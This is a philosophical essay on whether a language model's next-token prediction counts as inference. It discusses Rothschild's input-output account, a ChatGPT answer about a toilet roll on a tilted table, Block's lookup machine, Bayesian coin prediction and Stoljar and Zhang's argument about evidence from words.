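# Whether a language model's next-token prediction is inference, and what makes a continuation a good one

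## How a language model continues a text, and what "inference" means

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and returns more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Philosophers disagree about whether these programs make inferences, that is, move from premises to conclusions, when they answer questions and explain their answers. Some hold that a system infers if it takes in informative sentences and returns further informative sentences. Others require more, for instance that the system see the premises as support for its conclusion. The dispute is partly about machines and partly about the word "inference", which engineers, statisticians, logicians and philosophers each use differently.

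### How the text grows

A language model given the text "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained." might continue with "So the streets are wet", "It rained for three days", or "Nobody had brought an umbrella", using the same procedure in each case.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens enter a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units arranged in layers, with an adjustable weight on every connection. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, this revision relies on attention, a mechanism that mixes information from other tokens into each token's list and gives more weight to the tokens that matter in the context. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the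 example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where the numbers for "it" have to include information from "class".

At the end of this run the network gives every token t in the vocabulary a score z(t), and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summed over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

One run from text to next-token distribution is called a forward pass. A small separate routine then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, so that the same text always gets the same continuation, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many systems draw at random and divide the scores by a setting called temperature, T, before applying the formula. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that at a temperature of 1, the model gives "So" a probability of 0.40 and "Nobody" 0.02 after "It rained."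 The draw can then determine whether the text continues with a conclusion ("So") or the start of a story ("Nobody"). "So" is twenty times as likely as "Nobody" at this temperature, and four hundred times as likely at 0.5, because halving the temperature squares the ratio.

The routine appends the chosen token, and the longer text goes through the network again. Sentences arise by repetition of this loop until the routine picks a token that marks the end or reaches a limit on length. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

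P(w₁ … wₙ | text) = P(w₁ | text) × P(w₂ | text, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | text, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

If the model gives "So" a probability of 0.40, then "the" 0.50, "streets" 0.90, "are" 0.95 and "wet" 0.98, these multiply to give the five words together a probability of about 0.17. The probability of "wet" is high given that the text already contains "So the streets are", and much of the turn towards a conclusion happened earlier, at "So".

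The weights come from training. At each position in a vast amount of existing text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that came next. A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but has no particular tendency to answer questions. If the two sentences about rain look like the opening of a logic exercise, "So the streets are wet" is a likely continuation, whereas if they look like the opening of a novel, the continuation about the umbrella is more likely.

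Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train the model further on selected pairs of requests and answers, and then on answers that people have ranked, to make it favour helpful and honest ones. They also reward it for giving answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems. The model still generates text through the same loop, but post-training changes the distribution so that after the question "What follows?" nearly all the probability goes to continuations that answer it.

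Assistants often produce a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written before the final answer. If we add a third sentence to the example, "If the streets are wet, the trams run late", and ask whether the trams are running late, the model may write that it rained, that the streets are therefore wet, that the trams therefore run late, and then "Yes". The model generates these steps one token at a time, like any other text, but each step becomes part of the input for every token after it. We can therefore look for an inference both inside a single forward pass, where it isn't visible in the text, and across the written steps.

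Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model does not reason because it only predicts tokens. They find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out post-training, which optimises models for something other than predicting existing text. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete account of what the system does. A network trained to predict the last line of many proofs might come to compute what follows from the earlier lines, or it might find a regularity that takes less computation and works nearly as well. We cannot tell which from the training objective alone. Rejecting the argument therefore does not show that language models make inferences.

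### Four uses of one word

Engineers call running a trained model "inference", so in their usage a language model's next-token prediction is inference. The glossary note *Word of the Week Inference and Confidence* defines inference in machine learning as applying a trained model to new data to make predictions, also called "scoring". Training and comparing candidate models do not count. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* distinguishes online inference, in which a model produces a prediction on request, from offline inference, in which it produces a batch of predictions in advance and stores them. Its example of offline inference is a model that computes local weather forecasts every four hours for weather apps to fetch later. Another entry describes an email filter that outputs 0.72 "during inference", meaning a 72% chance that a message is spam.

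Statisticians use the word differently, to mean estimating unknown quantities from data, typically a feature of a whole population from a sample. For example, someone might inspect 200 streets after a storm, find 180 of them wet, and estimate the share of wet streets in the whole city with a margin of error. Training a language model, which sets billions of weights based on a body of text, fits this definition better than using the trained model does, although engineers call only the latter "inference".

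Logic studies what follows from what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* treats a logic as specifying a relation of consequence among statements, one that preserves truth because of their form. Whether that relation holds does not depend on anyone thinking about it. Logicians still speak of "rules of inference", the best known being modus ponens: from p and "if p then q", infer q.

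Philosophers and psychologists usually use "inference" to mean an event in someone's thinking, in which a person considers premises and draws a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone looking for Ann, who is either in the museum or at the concert. The searcher learns that she is not in the museum and concludes that she is at the concert. This conclusion is a new belief, which the searcher holds because of the two premises.

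Only this last sense is at issue when people ask whether next-token prediction is inference, yet official documents can blur it with the engineering sense. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, defines an AI system partly as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) call the capability to infer an indispensable condition, the one that separates AI from ordinary software. These non-binding guidelines apply the word to building a system as well as using it, and they list language models that learn to predict the next token among their examples of machine learning. They also cite an international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". Although this sounds like the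 philosophers' sense, a note to the standard allows a premise in AI to be a fact, a rule, a model, a feature or raw data.

The law doesn't settle whether a model that writes "So the streets are wet" has drawn a conclusion from the rain. It counts language models as systems that infer, and inference, according to that note, is reasoning from premises to conclusions. But if raw data can be a premise, then the pixels of a photograph are premises and the spam filter's 0.72 is a conclusion. Such a wide notion suits the Commission's purpose, which is to draw a boundary for regulators. The Commission even grants that some systems outside the Act can "infer in a narrow manner". In the engineering sense, the model also produced the sentence about the umbrella by inference.

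### What follows, and what one should believe

The logical and psychological senses are harder to keep apart, because a person who reasons well often ends up believing what follows from the premises. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman began an influential challenge by separating them. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) writes, "Reasoning is not argument or proof." On his account, it is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, which can include giving up a belief.

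Suppose a woman believes that if it rained, the streets are wet, and believes from a weather report that it rained. These beliefs imply that the streets are wet. Then she looks out of the window and sees dry asphalt. The implication still holds, so she should stop believing one of the premises. Perhaps the report was wrong, or perhaps the rain was too light or the sun too strong for the conditional to hold. Modus ponens doesn't determine which belief she should drop. Harman observes that it has no exceptions, whereas a rule that one may believe whatever one's beliefs imply would have many, so modus ponens cannot be a rule for revising beliefs.

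Harman also worries about clutter, because every belief implies endlessly many others. "It rained" implies that it rained or pigs can fly, that it rained or the moon is made of cheese, and so on. A finite mind that tried to collect all these consequences would get nothing else done. On his account, people instead look for the best overall view, one that explains as much as possible and changes existing beliefs no more than necessary.

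The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that Harman separates logic from reasoning too sharply because his conception of one or the other is too narrow, since some formal systems do describe how beliefs change. It also describes attempts to connect logic to belief. One proposal, associated with Hartry Field, is that a person who accepts an argument as valid ought not to believe the premises while failing to believe the conclusion. The woman at the window can satisfy that norm by dropping a premise, so her case does not refute it. The clutter objection is more troublesome, because the norm as it stands still requires people to believe the disjunction about the pigs. Harman himself admitted feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning.

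The distinction between implication and inference does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. *Logic and the Structure of Reasons* (2025), a Pufendorf Lecture at Lund University, still distinguishes relations of implication and incompatibility from the practices of people who infer. Implication, or entailment, is a relation between two statements in which the first cannot be true unless the second is, whereas inference is a step that somebody or something takes.

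Harman's definition of that step is demanding, though. If reasoning always revises beliefs, then a language model without beliefs cannot reason, and we can't decide whether a model infers until we know whether it has beliefs. There is some reason not to assume this definition from the start, since people also draw conclusions from suppositions they reject. A mathematician may assume the opposite of a theorem to refute it, and it would be odd to say that she infers nothing until a belief changes.

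### Kinds of inference

Inferences come in several kinds, each with its own standard of success. The standard for deduction is validity. An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are wet" is valid, but it is unsound if it did not rain.

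That argument is valid because of its form, so it stays valid if rain and streets are consistently replaced with anything else. In "Montreal is north of New York, so New York is south of Montreal", the meanings of "north" and "south" guarantee that the conclusion is true if the premise is. "Anna is taller than Ben, so Ben is richer than Anna" has the same form, but its premise doesn't support its conclusion. Wilfrid Sellars, who introduced the idea in the 1950s, called inferences that depend on content in this way material inferences. A traditional logician would say the Montreal argument has an unstated premise about directions, but Sellars thought it was complete without one.

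One of Sellars's examples was the step from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet". The running example includes the conditional linking the two, which Sellars thought a speaker could leave out. Without it, "It rained. So the streets are wet" is still a sensible thing to say, but the premise no longer guarantees the conclusion. Someone who then learns that the street is under a glass roof should withdraw the conclusion. Most everyday reasoning can be overturned by new information in this way, whereas a valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added.

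Induction goes from observed cases to a general claim or to the next case. Someone who has seen wet streets after each of fifty showers, and concludes that rain wets the streets, has reached the conditional of the example by induction. Abduction goes from a fact to its best explanation, as in "The streets are wet, so it probably rained." That step is a fallacy if it is meant as a deduction from "If it rained, the streets are wet", because a burst pipe would also wet the streets. The same step may be reasonable as an abduction, depending on how common burst pipes are.

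### Three continuations, two questions

"So the streets are wet" follows from the two sentences before it. "It rained for three days" does not follow from them, though it does entail that it rained. "Nobody had brought an umbrella" neither follows from the given text nor conflicts with it.

The conclusion follows from the premises as a matter of logic, whatever any model does. Whether the model *drew* the conclusion is a separate question. Its training text may have contained the same three sentences about rain many times, and it may have completed them as a person completes a proverb. The word "so" doesn't settle the question either. A model can write it out of habit, and a speaker who says "It rained; the streets are wet" may have inferred the second clause from the first without using the word.

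We therefore need to ask separately whether any of these continuations is an inference and what would make it good. "So it was a Tuesday" could be an inference, though a terrible one, and a sentence in one book can entail a sentence in another without anybody having inferred anything. Quality also has more than one part, since a conclusion can follow validly from false premises, or be true but useless, like the disjunction about the pigs. On the input-output account, returning informative sentences in response to informative sentences is enough for inference, so all three continuations would seem to qualify. But it is possible that none of them meets the taking condition, which requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw it for that reason.

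## A toilet roll on a tilted table: sentences in, sentences out

Rothschild (2024) states the input-output account in *Language and Thought*. He defines inference as drawing conclusions from a body of information. If it is raining and you are outside with no umbrella or hat, you can infer that your head will get wet. Prediction is the kind of inference that goes from what has happened so far to what will happen next. He concludes that predicting how texts continue is "a very basic computational model of all forms of inference" in language. On this account, a system that takes in sentences expressing information and returns more of them can count as inferring. When he lightly edited the paper in May 2026, he added that models which write out their reasoning before they answer support his conclusions.

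A language model therefore makes some inferences just by producing coherent, informative English. The key question for Rothschild is how good those inferences are. He thinks that language models reason fairly well about many subjects, such as causes, people and numbers, and that they do so because they work with text. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, whereas a fifteen-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million even at low quality, most of which encode details like the thief's appearance. Predicting text therefore involves far fewer possibilities than predicting video, and the people who wrote the text have already picked out what matters.

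Rothschild expects some critics to say that language models cannot reason because they lack the right mental states, intentions or connections to the world. He replies that these critics use "reason" in a different sense. He asks only whether a system can draw reasonable inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out".

This account covers deduction, induction and everyday guesswork, and it lets us compare systems without first settling what a mind is. It also suggests why training on next-token prediction should produce anything useful. Writers who state premises often then state a conclusion, so a network that predicts their texts well must often get the conclusion right.

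But "an inference" can mean either a step that somebody takes or the sentence at the end of that step, and the reply covers only the second sense. A system that produces reasonable inferences in this sense produces sentences that would be reasonable conclusions from what it received. The critics were asking whether it also took the step. Someone who thinks that a reasoner must see the premises as support can accept everything Rothschild reports about the output of language models and still deny that they infer.

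### What ChatGPT wrote about the roll

In his main example, from 7 August 2024, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper if you put it on a table that is uneven because one leg is an inch shorter than the other three. It was his first try at such an example, and he offers it as an illustration rather than experimental evidence. ChatGPT answered that the table would tilt towards the short leg and gravity would make the roll move down the slope, slowly or quickly, until something stopped it. It added that the roll might fall off the edge. Rothschild finds the answer unsophisticated but cogent.

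ChatGPT's answer is rather mixed when judged claim by claim. The opening, which repeats the question's statement that the table is uneven, and the closing summary are both padding.

The lengths of the legs don't imply that the table tilts, though that sounds like the safest claim. A square table with one short leg can stand level on the other three, with the short one an inch off the floor, or it can lean onto the short leg and lift the opposite one. The weight of the roll can determine which happens. If you put it on the far side from the short leg, the table may well stay level. However, the question describes the table as uneven, which most readers will take to mean that it slopes.

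Even on a slope, the roll has to lie on its side to roll. People often stand toilet rolls on end, where they can only slide. If the legs of a square table are 30 inches apart, the short leg tilts the top by just under three degrees, which is too little to make a wrapped roll slide on most surfaces. A roll on its side might stay put too, if its axis points down the slope or if the soft paper flattens enough underneath to hold it. ChatGPT mentioned the angle and the friction only as things that affect how fast the roll moves, but they also determine whether it moves at all.

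These are reasonable things to leave unsaid. The conclusion is sensible but not guaranteed, like Sellars's step from rain to wet streets, and a person who gave the same answer would not seem to have reasoned badly.

ChatGPT's list of what might stop the roll is worse. It includes the edge of the table, which won't stop the roll unless it has a rim, and the next item in the answer says the roll falls off there. It also includes a point where friction and slope balance, but a flat top has the same slope everywhere, so a roll that has started to move down it won't reach such a point unless the surface changes. The last claim, that the roll might eventually fall if nothing stops it and the tilt is significant, more or less follows, but ChatGPT hedged it so heavily that it could hardly be wrong.

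An account of inference must count the claim about the table's edge as an inference, even though it is a bad one. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), even the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who demands much more of a reasoner than Rothschild does, holds that a bad inference is still an inference. On his view, it lacks some further property, such as passing on justification from the premises to the conclusion.

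### Birds and nests

For contrast, Rothschild imagines a system that is fluent but stupid. When he asks it why different US states have different birds as mascots, it replies, "Birds build nests in many states." The reply is grammatical, true and roughly on topic, but it explains nothing. Rothschild uses this example to argue against the suspicion that language models have mastered only language. A system could master language and still answer almost no questions correctly, so the sensible answers of actual models are evidence of more than fluency.

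That seems right as an argument about ability, but the case is awkward for the input-output account. The question about mascots conveys information, since it presupposes that different states have different birds, and the reply conveys some more. By Rothschild's standard, the imagined system therefore infers, though badly, and so does ChatGPT when it makes its claim about the table's edge. Yet they seem to fail in different ways. ChatGPT's claim is a wrong answer about this roll on this table, whereas the remark about nests would have been no better or worse if the question had been why several states share the *same* bird.

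Simpler devices also qualify. An answering machine that plays "We are closed until Monday" to every caller takes in informative sentences and returns one.

### When a continuation is not a conclusion

Rothschild grants in a footnote that we wouldn't naturally call merely continuing a sentence a form of inference, so only some next-token prediction can count. A forward pass yields only a distribution over single tokens. If the text so far is "The roll lies on its", the next token may be "side", and neither the fragment nor the added word is true or false by itself. On Rothschild's account, therefore, any inference belongs to an exchange of whole sentences, which takes many forward passes.

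Others use "inference" more broadly. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) grants that choosing the next word is an inference, though a purely statistical one, and says it resembles reasoning because human reasoning is embedded in the patterns of the training text. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference under uncertainty, and that researchers should study its measurable properties. The statistical use of the term is fine, but if every choice of a word is an inference, then "side" results from an inference too, and we still need some way to tell conclusions from other continuations.

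*Talking About Large Language Models*, by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), contains several useful examples, although he chose them for another purpose. A model given "Twinkle twinkle" will probably add "little star". This involves no premise, because the opening of the rhyme states nothing. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", the model adds "Neil Armstrong", which makes a true sentence. But nothing in the fragment favours Armstrong over Buzz Aldrin, so the name has to come from the model's trained weights, and "recall" seems a better word for this than "inference". When a model completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", it continues a story.

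Shanahan also considers the prompt "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", to which a good continuation is "Socrates is mortal". Here, too, the model finishes a sentence, but the unfinished sentence already contains two complete premises. So an unfinished input sentence doesn't by itself rule out inference. Shanahan denies that we are instructing the model to carry out a deduction when we give it this prompt, because he thinks we are really asking which words are likely to come next. That is a claim about the subject matter of the model's premises, and it needs its own argument.

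Suppose now that the input is complete: "The table slopes, and the roll lies on its side across the slope." A model might continue with any of these sentences:

- "Marta had bought it that morning."
- "The table is not level."
- "Is there anything in its way?"
- "Birds build nests in many states."
- "So the roll will start to move."

Only the last is clearly a conclusion. The others continue a story, repeat a premise, ask a question and change the subject. Most of them could be excellent continuations in the right text. A novelist might want the sentence about Marta, and a physics teacher might ask the question, so a continuation can be good without being an inference.

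### Four conditions

We can try to repair the account by asking what each of these continuations lacks. That suggests four conditions:

1. The input states something.
2. The output states something further.
3. The output would change if a relevant premise changed.
4. The system puts the output forward as following from the input.

The table applies them to the cases so far.

| Continuation | Input states something | States something further | Depends on a relevant premise | Put forward as following |
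|---|---|---|---|---|
| "side", after "The roll lies on its" | No | No | No | No |
| "Marta had bought it that morning" | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The table is not level" | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Not usually |
| "Is there anything in its way?" | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| "Birds build nests in many states", as a reply about mascots | Yes, by presupposition | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| "So the roll will start to move" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
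| ChatGPT's claim that the edge may stop the roll | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The conditions count the claim about the edge as an inference but not the remark about nests, so they allow for bad inferences without including every irrelevant reply. They still have gaps, however.

The first has to cover suppositions, because Rothschild's question begins with "Suppose" and nobody claims that the table exists. Some conclusions need no premises, like "Either the roll will move or it won't". Logicians derive these from nothing, and we could treat them as a limiting case.

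The word "further" causes a problem in the second. One standard way to measure the information in a statement is by the possibilities it rules out. Write [P] for the set of possible situations in which the premises are true and [C] for the set in which the conclusion is true. The premises entail the conclusion exactly when [P] lies entirely inside [C]. In that case [P] ∩ [C] = [P], so someone who already accepts the premises rules out nothing more by accepting the conclusion. If "further" meant new information in this sense, no valid deduction would count as an inference, which is absurd. The condition should therefore require a new claim, one that is not already among the premises. This blurs the boundary, since "The table is not level" is a mere rewording for most readers but might be a real step for a child who is learning what "slopes" means.

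The third condition matters most. The answer about the roll should change if all four legs were equal, but not if the paper were pink instead of white. A model that draws its tokens at random may give different answers to the same question, so we should compare the conclusion's probability before and after the change. The sentence about Marta fails because she could have bought the roll that morning whether or not the table slopes.

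But an output can depend on the input without the input supporting it. If we ask the fluent, stupid system why states have different *flowers*, it may tell us that flowers grow in many states, so its reply varies with the question. The condition therefore requires a *relevant* premise, meaning one that bears on whether the conclusion is true. This relies on the notion of support, which the input-output account was meant to avoid. The condition can also be too strict. Suppose that the table slopes and a cat is pushing the roll downhill. A person may infer from both premises that the roll will move, but the conclusion doesn't depend on either one alone, because if we remove one, the other still supports it.

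The fourth condition distinguishes conclusions from mere remarks. A word like "so" can mark a claim as a conclusion, and a question can too. After "What will happen to the roll?", each new claim in the reply counts as a consequence of the setup unless the reply indicates otherwise. Rothschild includes this in his own description of the skill when he speaks of asking a model, or otherwise inducing it, to state what it can infer. But the condition concerns how a claim is presented. As with the wet streets, the word "so" doesn't settle whether anyone drew a conclusion. On a stricter reading, only someone who can be held responsible for a claim can put it forward, which would exclude much more than stories and questions.

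### A machine that looks everything up

There is a deeper problem that a fifth condition of the same kind won't solve. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He described a machine that has this capacity but no intelligence.

Block imagines a large team of programmers who record every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because only finitely many strings of letters can be typed in an hour. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with A, B and C. Block suggests that the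 programmers give the responses his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

If we ask this machine about the toilet roll, it finds our question in its list and types the good answer recorded after it. The question describes a situation, and the answer adds a claim about what will happen and presents it as a consequence. The machine even meets the third condition, because if we ask instead about a table with four equal legs, it finds a different recorded conversation, in which a programmer has written that the roll will stay where it is.

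This holds for any condition of that kind. If a system receives one of a finite number of inputs x and returns an output f(x), a table can list f(x) for every x, or the probability of each output if the system draws at random. A machine that looks up its outputs in the table then has the same inputs and outputs as the original system. So if working something out differs from looking it up, no condition on inputs and outputs alone can capture the difference.

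Nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate, which he calls utterly arbitrary, of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, there would be (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. Another philosopher, Daniel Dennett, proposed adding to that claim that an intelligent system must avoid such explosive growth in the resources it needs. Block replies that this amendment already places a condition on the system's internal processing, so anyone who accepts it concedes his point.

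Rothschild makes a similar concession. He counts a system as a general reasoner only if it goes "beyond pure memorization or its near equivalent". He also says that a language model is, in effect, solving a reasoning problem unless the prompt and the reply both occur in the training data as a single sequence. Block's machine stores each question and its answer in this way. Rothschild could still say that the machine infers, since it does produce reasonable inferences. But his remarks on memorisation suggest that it doesn't, and they concern how a reply is produced. So, despite the slogan, his account is not purely about sentences in and sentences out.

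Perhaps the programmer who wrote the machine's answer inferred where the roll will go, and the machine just passes that answer on. Block has a similar case, in which a man plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But this can't fully explain why the machine is unintelligent, because, as Block notes, it would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had come about by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. He thinks it lacks a certain richness of processing, though he admits he can't say much about what that richness is. He doesn't require it to resemble human processing, and he would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

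Intelligence may also require more than inference does. A small program that applies modus ponens to typed sentences isn't intelligent, but many people would say it infers. But that program builds its conclusion from the premises, whereas Block's machine only matches the question against its list and would do the same if the recorded answers were nonsense.

The list in Block's imaginary machine covers every question, so the difference between looking up an answer and working it out has no practical consequences. The difference matters for actual systems because nobody can check all their answers. Shanahan points out that we can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, because the causal structure of its computation mirrors the logical structure of the problem. We don't have that guarantee for a language model that reaches correct answers by mimicking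 good arguments.

Language models are not literally lookup tables. Millière and Buckner note that they memorise some passages word for word, but also produce text that isn't in their training data, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. The training data is also too small to fill such a table. Ten trillion tokens contain at most 500 billion separate twenty-token sentences, about one for every two thousand in Block's estimate, and the table would need to hold whole conversations.

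A language model could, however, do something between looking an answer up and working it out. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who thinks that language models succeed mainly by interpolation, handling new questions much as they would similar ones in their training data. A system that had met thousands of sentences about balls on ramps could produce most of ChatGPT's answer in this way. It might also pick up the idea of a point where friction and slope balance, which belongs in discussions of objects at rest. One way to test for interpolation is to ask about a roll standing on its end. A system that relied on the resemblance to a ball on a ramp would probably still predict that it would roll towards the edge.

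## Predicting the word "bananas": premises about words or about the world

Prediction can be inference in the strict statistical sense even when it produces no sentence. For example, suppose a small network is trained only to predict the next letter in strings of H and T, each recording the tosses of a different coin. The coins range from nearly always landing heads to nearly always landing tails, and every bias in that range is equally common. The network is then given ten letters from a new coin, seven of which are H.

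### Seven heads in ten tosses

The network should give H a probability of (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.67. To see why, write θ for the coin's unknown chance of landing heads. A coin with chance θ produces any particular string of seven heads and three tails with probability θ⁷(1 − θ)³. All values of θ were equally likely beforehand, so by Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change probabilities, the probability of each value after the tosses is proportional to that number. The chance of another head is the average of θ, weighted by these new probabilities:

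P(H next) = ∫ θ⁸(1 − θ)³ dθ / ∫ θ⁷(1 − θ)³ dθ = (1/1980) / (1/1320) = 2/3, where both integrals run from 0 to 1.

The two fractions are also frequencies in the training strings. About one string in 1,320 starts with these ten letters, and about one in 1,980 starts with them followed by an H.

Nobody has to give the network this formula, because training pushes it towards the Bayesian answer. The usual training penalty, as the philosopher of science Wolfgang Pietsch explains in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. If H comes next two-thirds of the time, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.637, when the network predicts 0.67. The penalty is 0.639 if the network predicts the observed frequency of 0.70, and 0.693 if it ignores the tosses and predicts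 0.50.

The network has inferred something in the statisticians' sense. The ten tosses support a prediction about the eleventh that they don't contain, and the network's probability moves by the amount the evidence warrants. The network also has to keep track of how much evidence its prediction rests on. After a single toss that lands heads, the right prediction is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), which is 0.67 again. But a second head should then raise it to 0.75, whereas another head after the ten tosses should raise it only to 0.69. A network that kept only its latest prediction would treat these two cases the same and soon predict badly.

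A probability for one letter isn't a claim, and the network doesn't present anything as following from the tosses. The prediction therefore fails two of the four conditions for telling conclusions from other continuations. Those conditions cover only conclusions stated in language, and statistical inference is broader than that. Statistical inference also doesn't require much, since a pocket calculator that counted the letters and applied the formula would make the same predictions, and few people would say it was thinking about coins.

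### Nine or eleven?

Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, which engineers call in-context learning. *How LLMs Might Think* gives a simple case. The prompt pairs x = 1 with y = 3, x = 2 with y = 5 and x = 3 with y = 7, and the model has to give the value of y for x = 4. A model that has picked up the rule y = 2x + 1 answers 9.

In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. Training texts differ in hidden features, such as topic and format, and a model has to infer these features from a text's opening to predict the rest well. The hidden features play the same role as the coin's bias.

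In the numerical example the hidden feature is a rule. The rule y = 2x + 1 fits all three pairs, but so does the rule that lists the odd prime numbers in order, and the next of those is 11. Both rules predict the three pairs with certainty, so the prediction depends on how common each rule was in training. If linear rules were fifty times as common as lists of primes, and we ignore all other rules, the model should give 9 a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98. A fourth pair with 11 in it would rule out y = 2x + 1 and leave only the list of primes.

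Good prediction requires weighing rules in this way, but actual models may not do it. A network might get the same answers by a cruder method that works on most prompts.

*How LLMs Might Think* raises a different objection. It grants that in-context learning looks like learning and not much like association. But a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a model has beliefs at all, the paper argues, they are stored in the weights, so nothing we type can become a belief, and the model can't draw conclusions from reasons it doesn't believe.

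I don't think fixed weights show this much, because the coin network's estimate moves from 0.50 to 0.67 as it reads, even though its weights are fixed too. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), look for a model's representations in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes afresh for each text. These temporary states may not be beliefs, but it is possible to reason from something without believing it, as a mathematician does when she assumes the opposite of the theorem she wants to prove.

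### From the word to the fruit

The coin network has never met a coin. We can describe its estimate as an estimate of the coin's bias, but we could equally describe it as an estimate of how often one letter will appear. For a language model, the choice between these descriptions matters a great deal, and the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, rest an argument on it. With bananas as the example, it goes like this:

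1. If ChatGPT thinks, its evidence consists of facts about words, such as how often "yellow" follows "bananas are".
2. Facts of this kind don't support conclusions about the world, such as that bananas are yellow.
3. So if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
4. Thinkers are rational.
5. So ChatGPT does not think.

According to *How LLMs Might Think*, Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. They also accept that inferring is a kind of thinking, so their conclusion rules out inference in the philosophers' sense but not in the statisticians'.

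The mistake they have in mind is confusing use with mention. "Bananas have skins" uses the word "bananas" to talk about the fruit, whereas "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions the word to describe it. Inferring "Bananas are yellow" from "The word 'yellow' often follows 'bananas are'" moves from a premise that mentions the words to a conclusion that uses them. A system that always did this would keep making the same bad inference, no matter how many of its conclusions happened to be true.

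*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) supports the premise about evidence. When a model learns that Paris is the capital of France, it processes many strings in which "Paris", "capital" and "France" appear in regular patterns, which are patterns in what people write about the world. On this view, the model recombines quoted material, and the human reader supplies the link to the actual city. Shanahan took a similar view of the prompt about Socrates.

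### Evidence about words

Facts about words can support conclusions about fruit, though, if we know enough about the people who wrote the words. Suppose that writers who mention the colour of bananas say "yellow" 90% of the time if bananas are yellow and 5% of the time if they aren't. Each independent description that says "yellow" then multiplies the odds that bananas are yellow by 18. Someone who had never seen a banana could therefore learn its colour by reading.

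The explorer would have to be careful. English texts mention black sheep far out of proportion to their numbers, partly because of the idiom and partly because people tend to write about what is unusual. Many texts also copy one another, so a thousand descriptions may include only a few independent ones. She can allow for this because she knows that books have authors, that authors mostly use "bananas" for a certain fruit, and that they have some reason to get its colour right.

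That background knowledge is about people and fruit. If *all* of a model's premises are about words, the model can't have any of that knowledge, and the step to the colour of bananas is unsupported. So Stoljar and Zhang can defend their claim about support only if the premise about evidence is true without exception. A few premises about writers and what they describe would be enough to make a great deal of text evidence about the world.

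Perhaps the model's conclusions, like its premises, are about words, and it concludes only that "yellow" will probably come next. *How LLMs Might Think* reports that Stoljar and Zhang consider this possibility and think it does little to help their opponents, since the model would then make correct inferences only about tokens. But their argument was supposed to show that ChatGPT doesn't think at all. On their own definition, a system that makes mostly correct inferences about tokens is rational, so the claim that ChatGPT would be an irrational thinker fails. ChatGPT would still be a thinker, though it would think only about tokens and not about bananas.

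### Being wrong most of the time

*How LLMs Might Think* disputes the premise that thinkers are rational. An irrational system makes incorrect inferences, such as ChatGPT's claim about the table's edge, but these are still inferences, and to infer is to think. So if ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks. The paper also allows for a system that is neither rational nor irrational because it moves between thoughts by association.

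This is right about individual mistakes, but it doesn't refute the premise. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that anything irrational would have to be a thinker, and add that nothing is irrational in their sense, because nobody gets *most* inferences wrong. That claim is defensible. A gambler who thinks a win is due after ten losses reasons badly about roulette, but he made hundreds of sound inferences about doors, traffic and the weather on the way to the casino. To refute the premise, we would need a thinker that makes more bad inferences than good ones overall.

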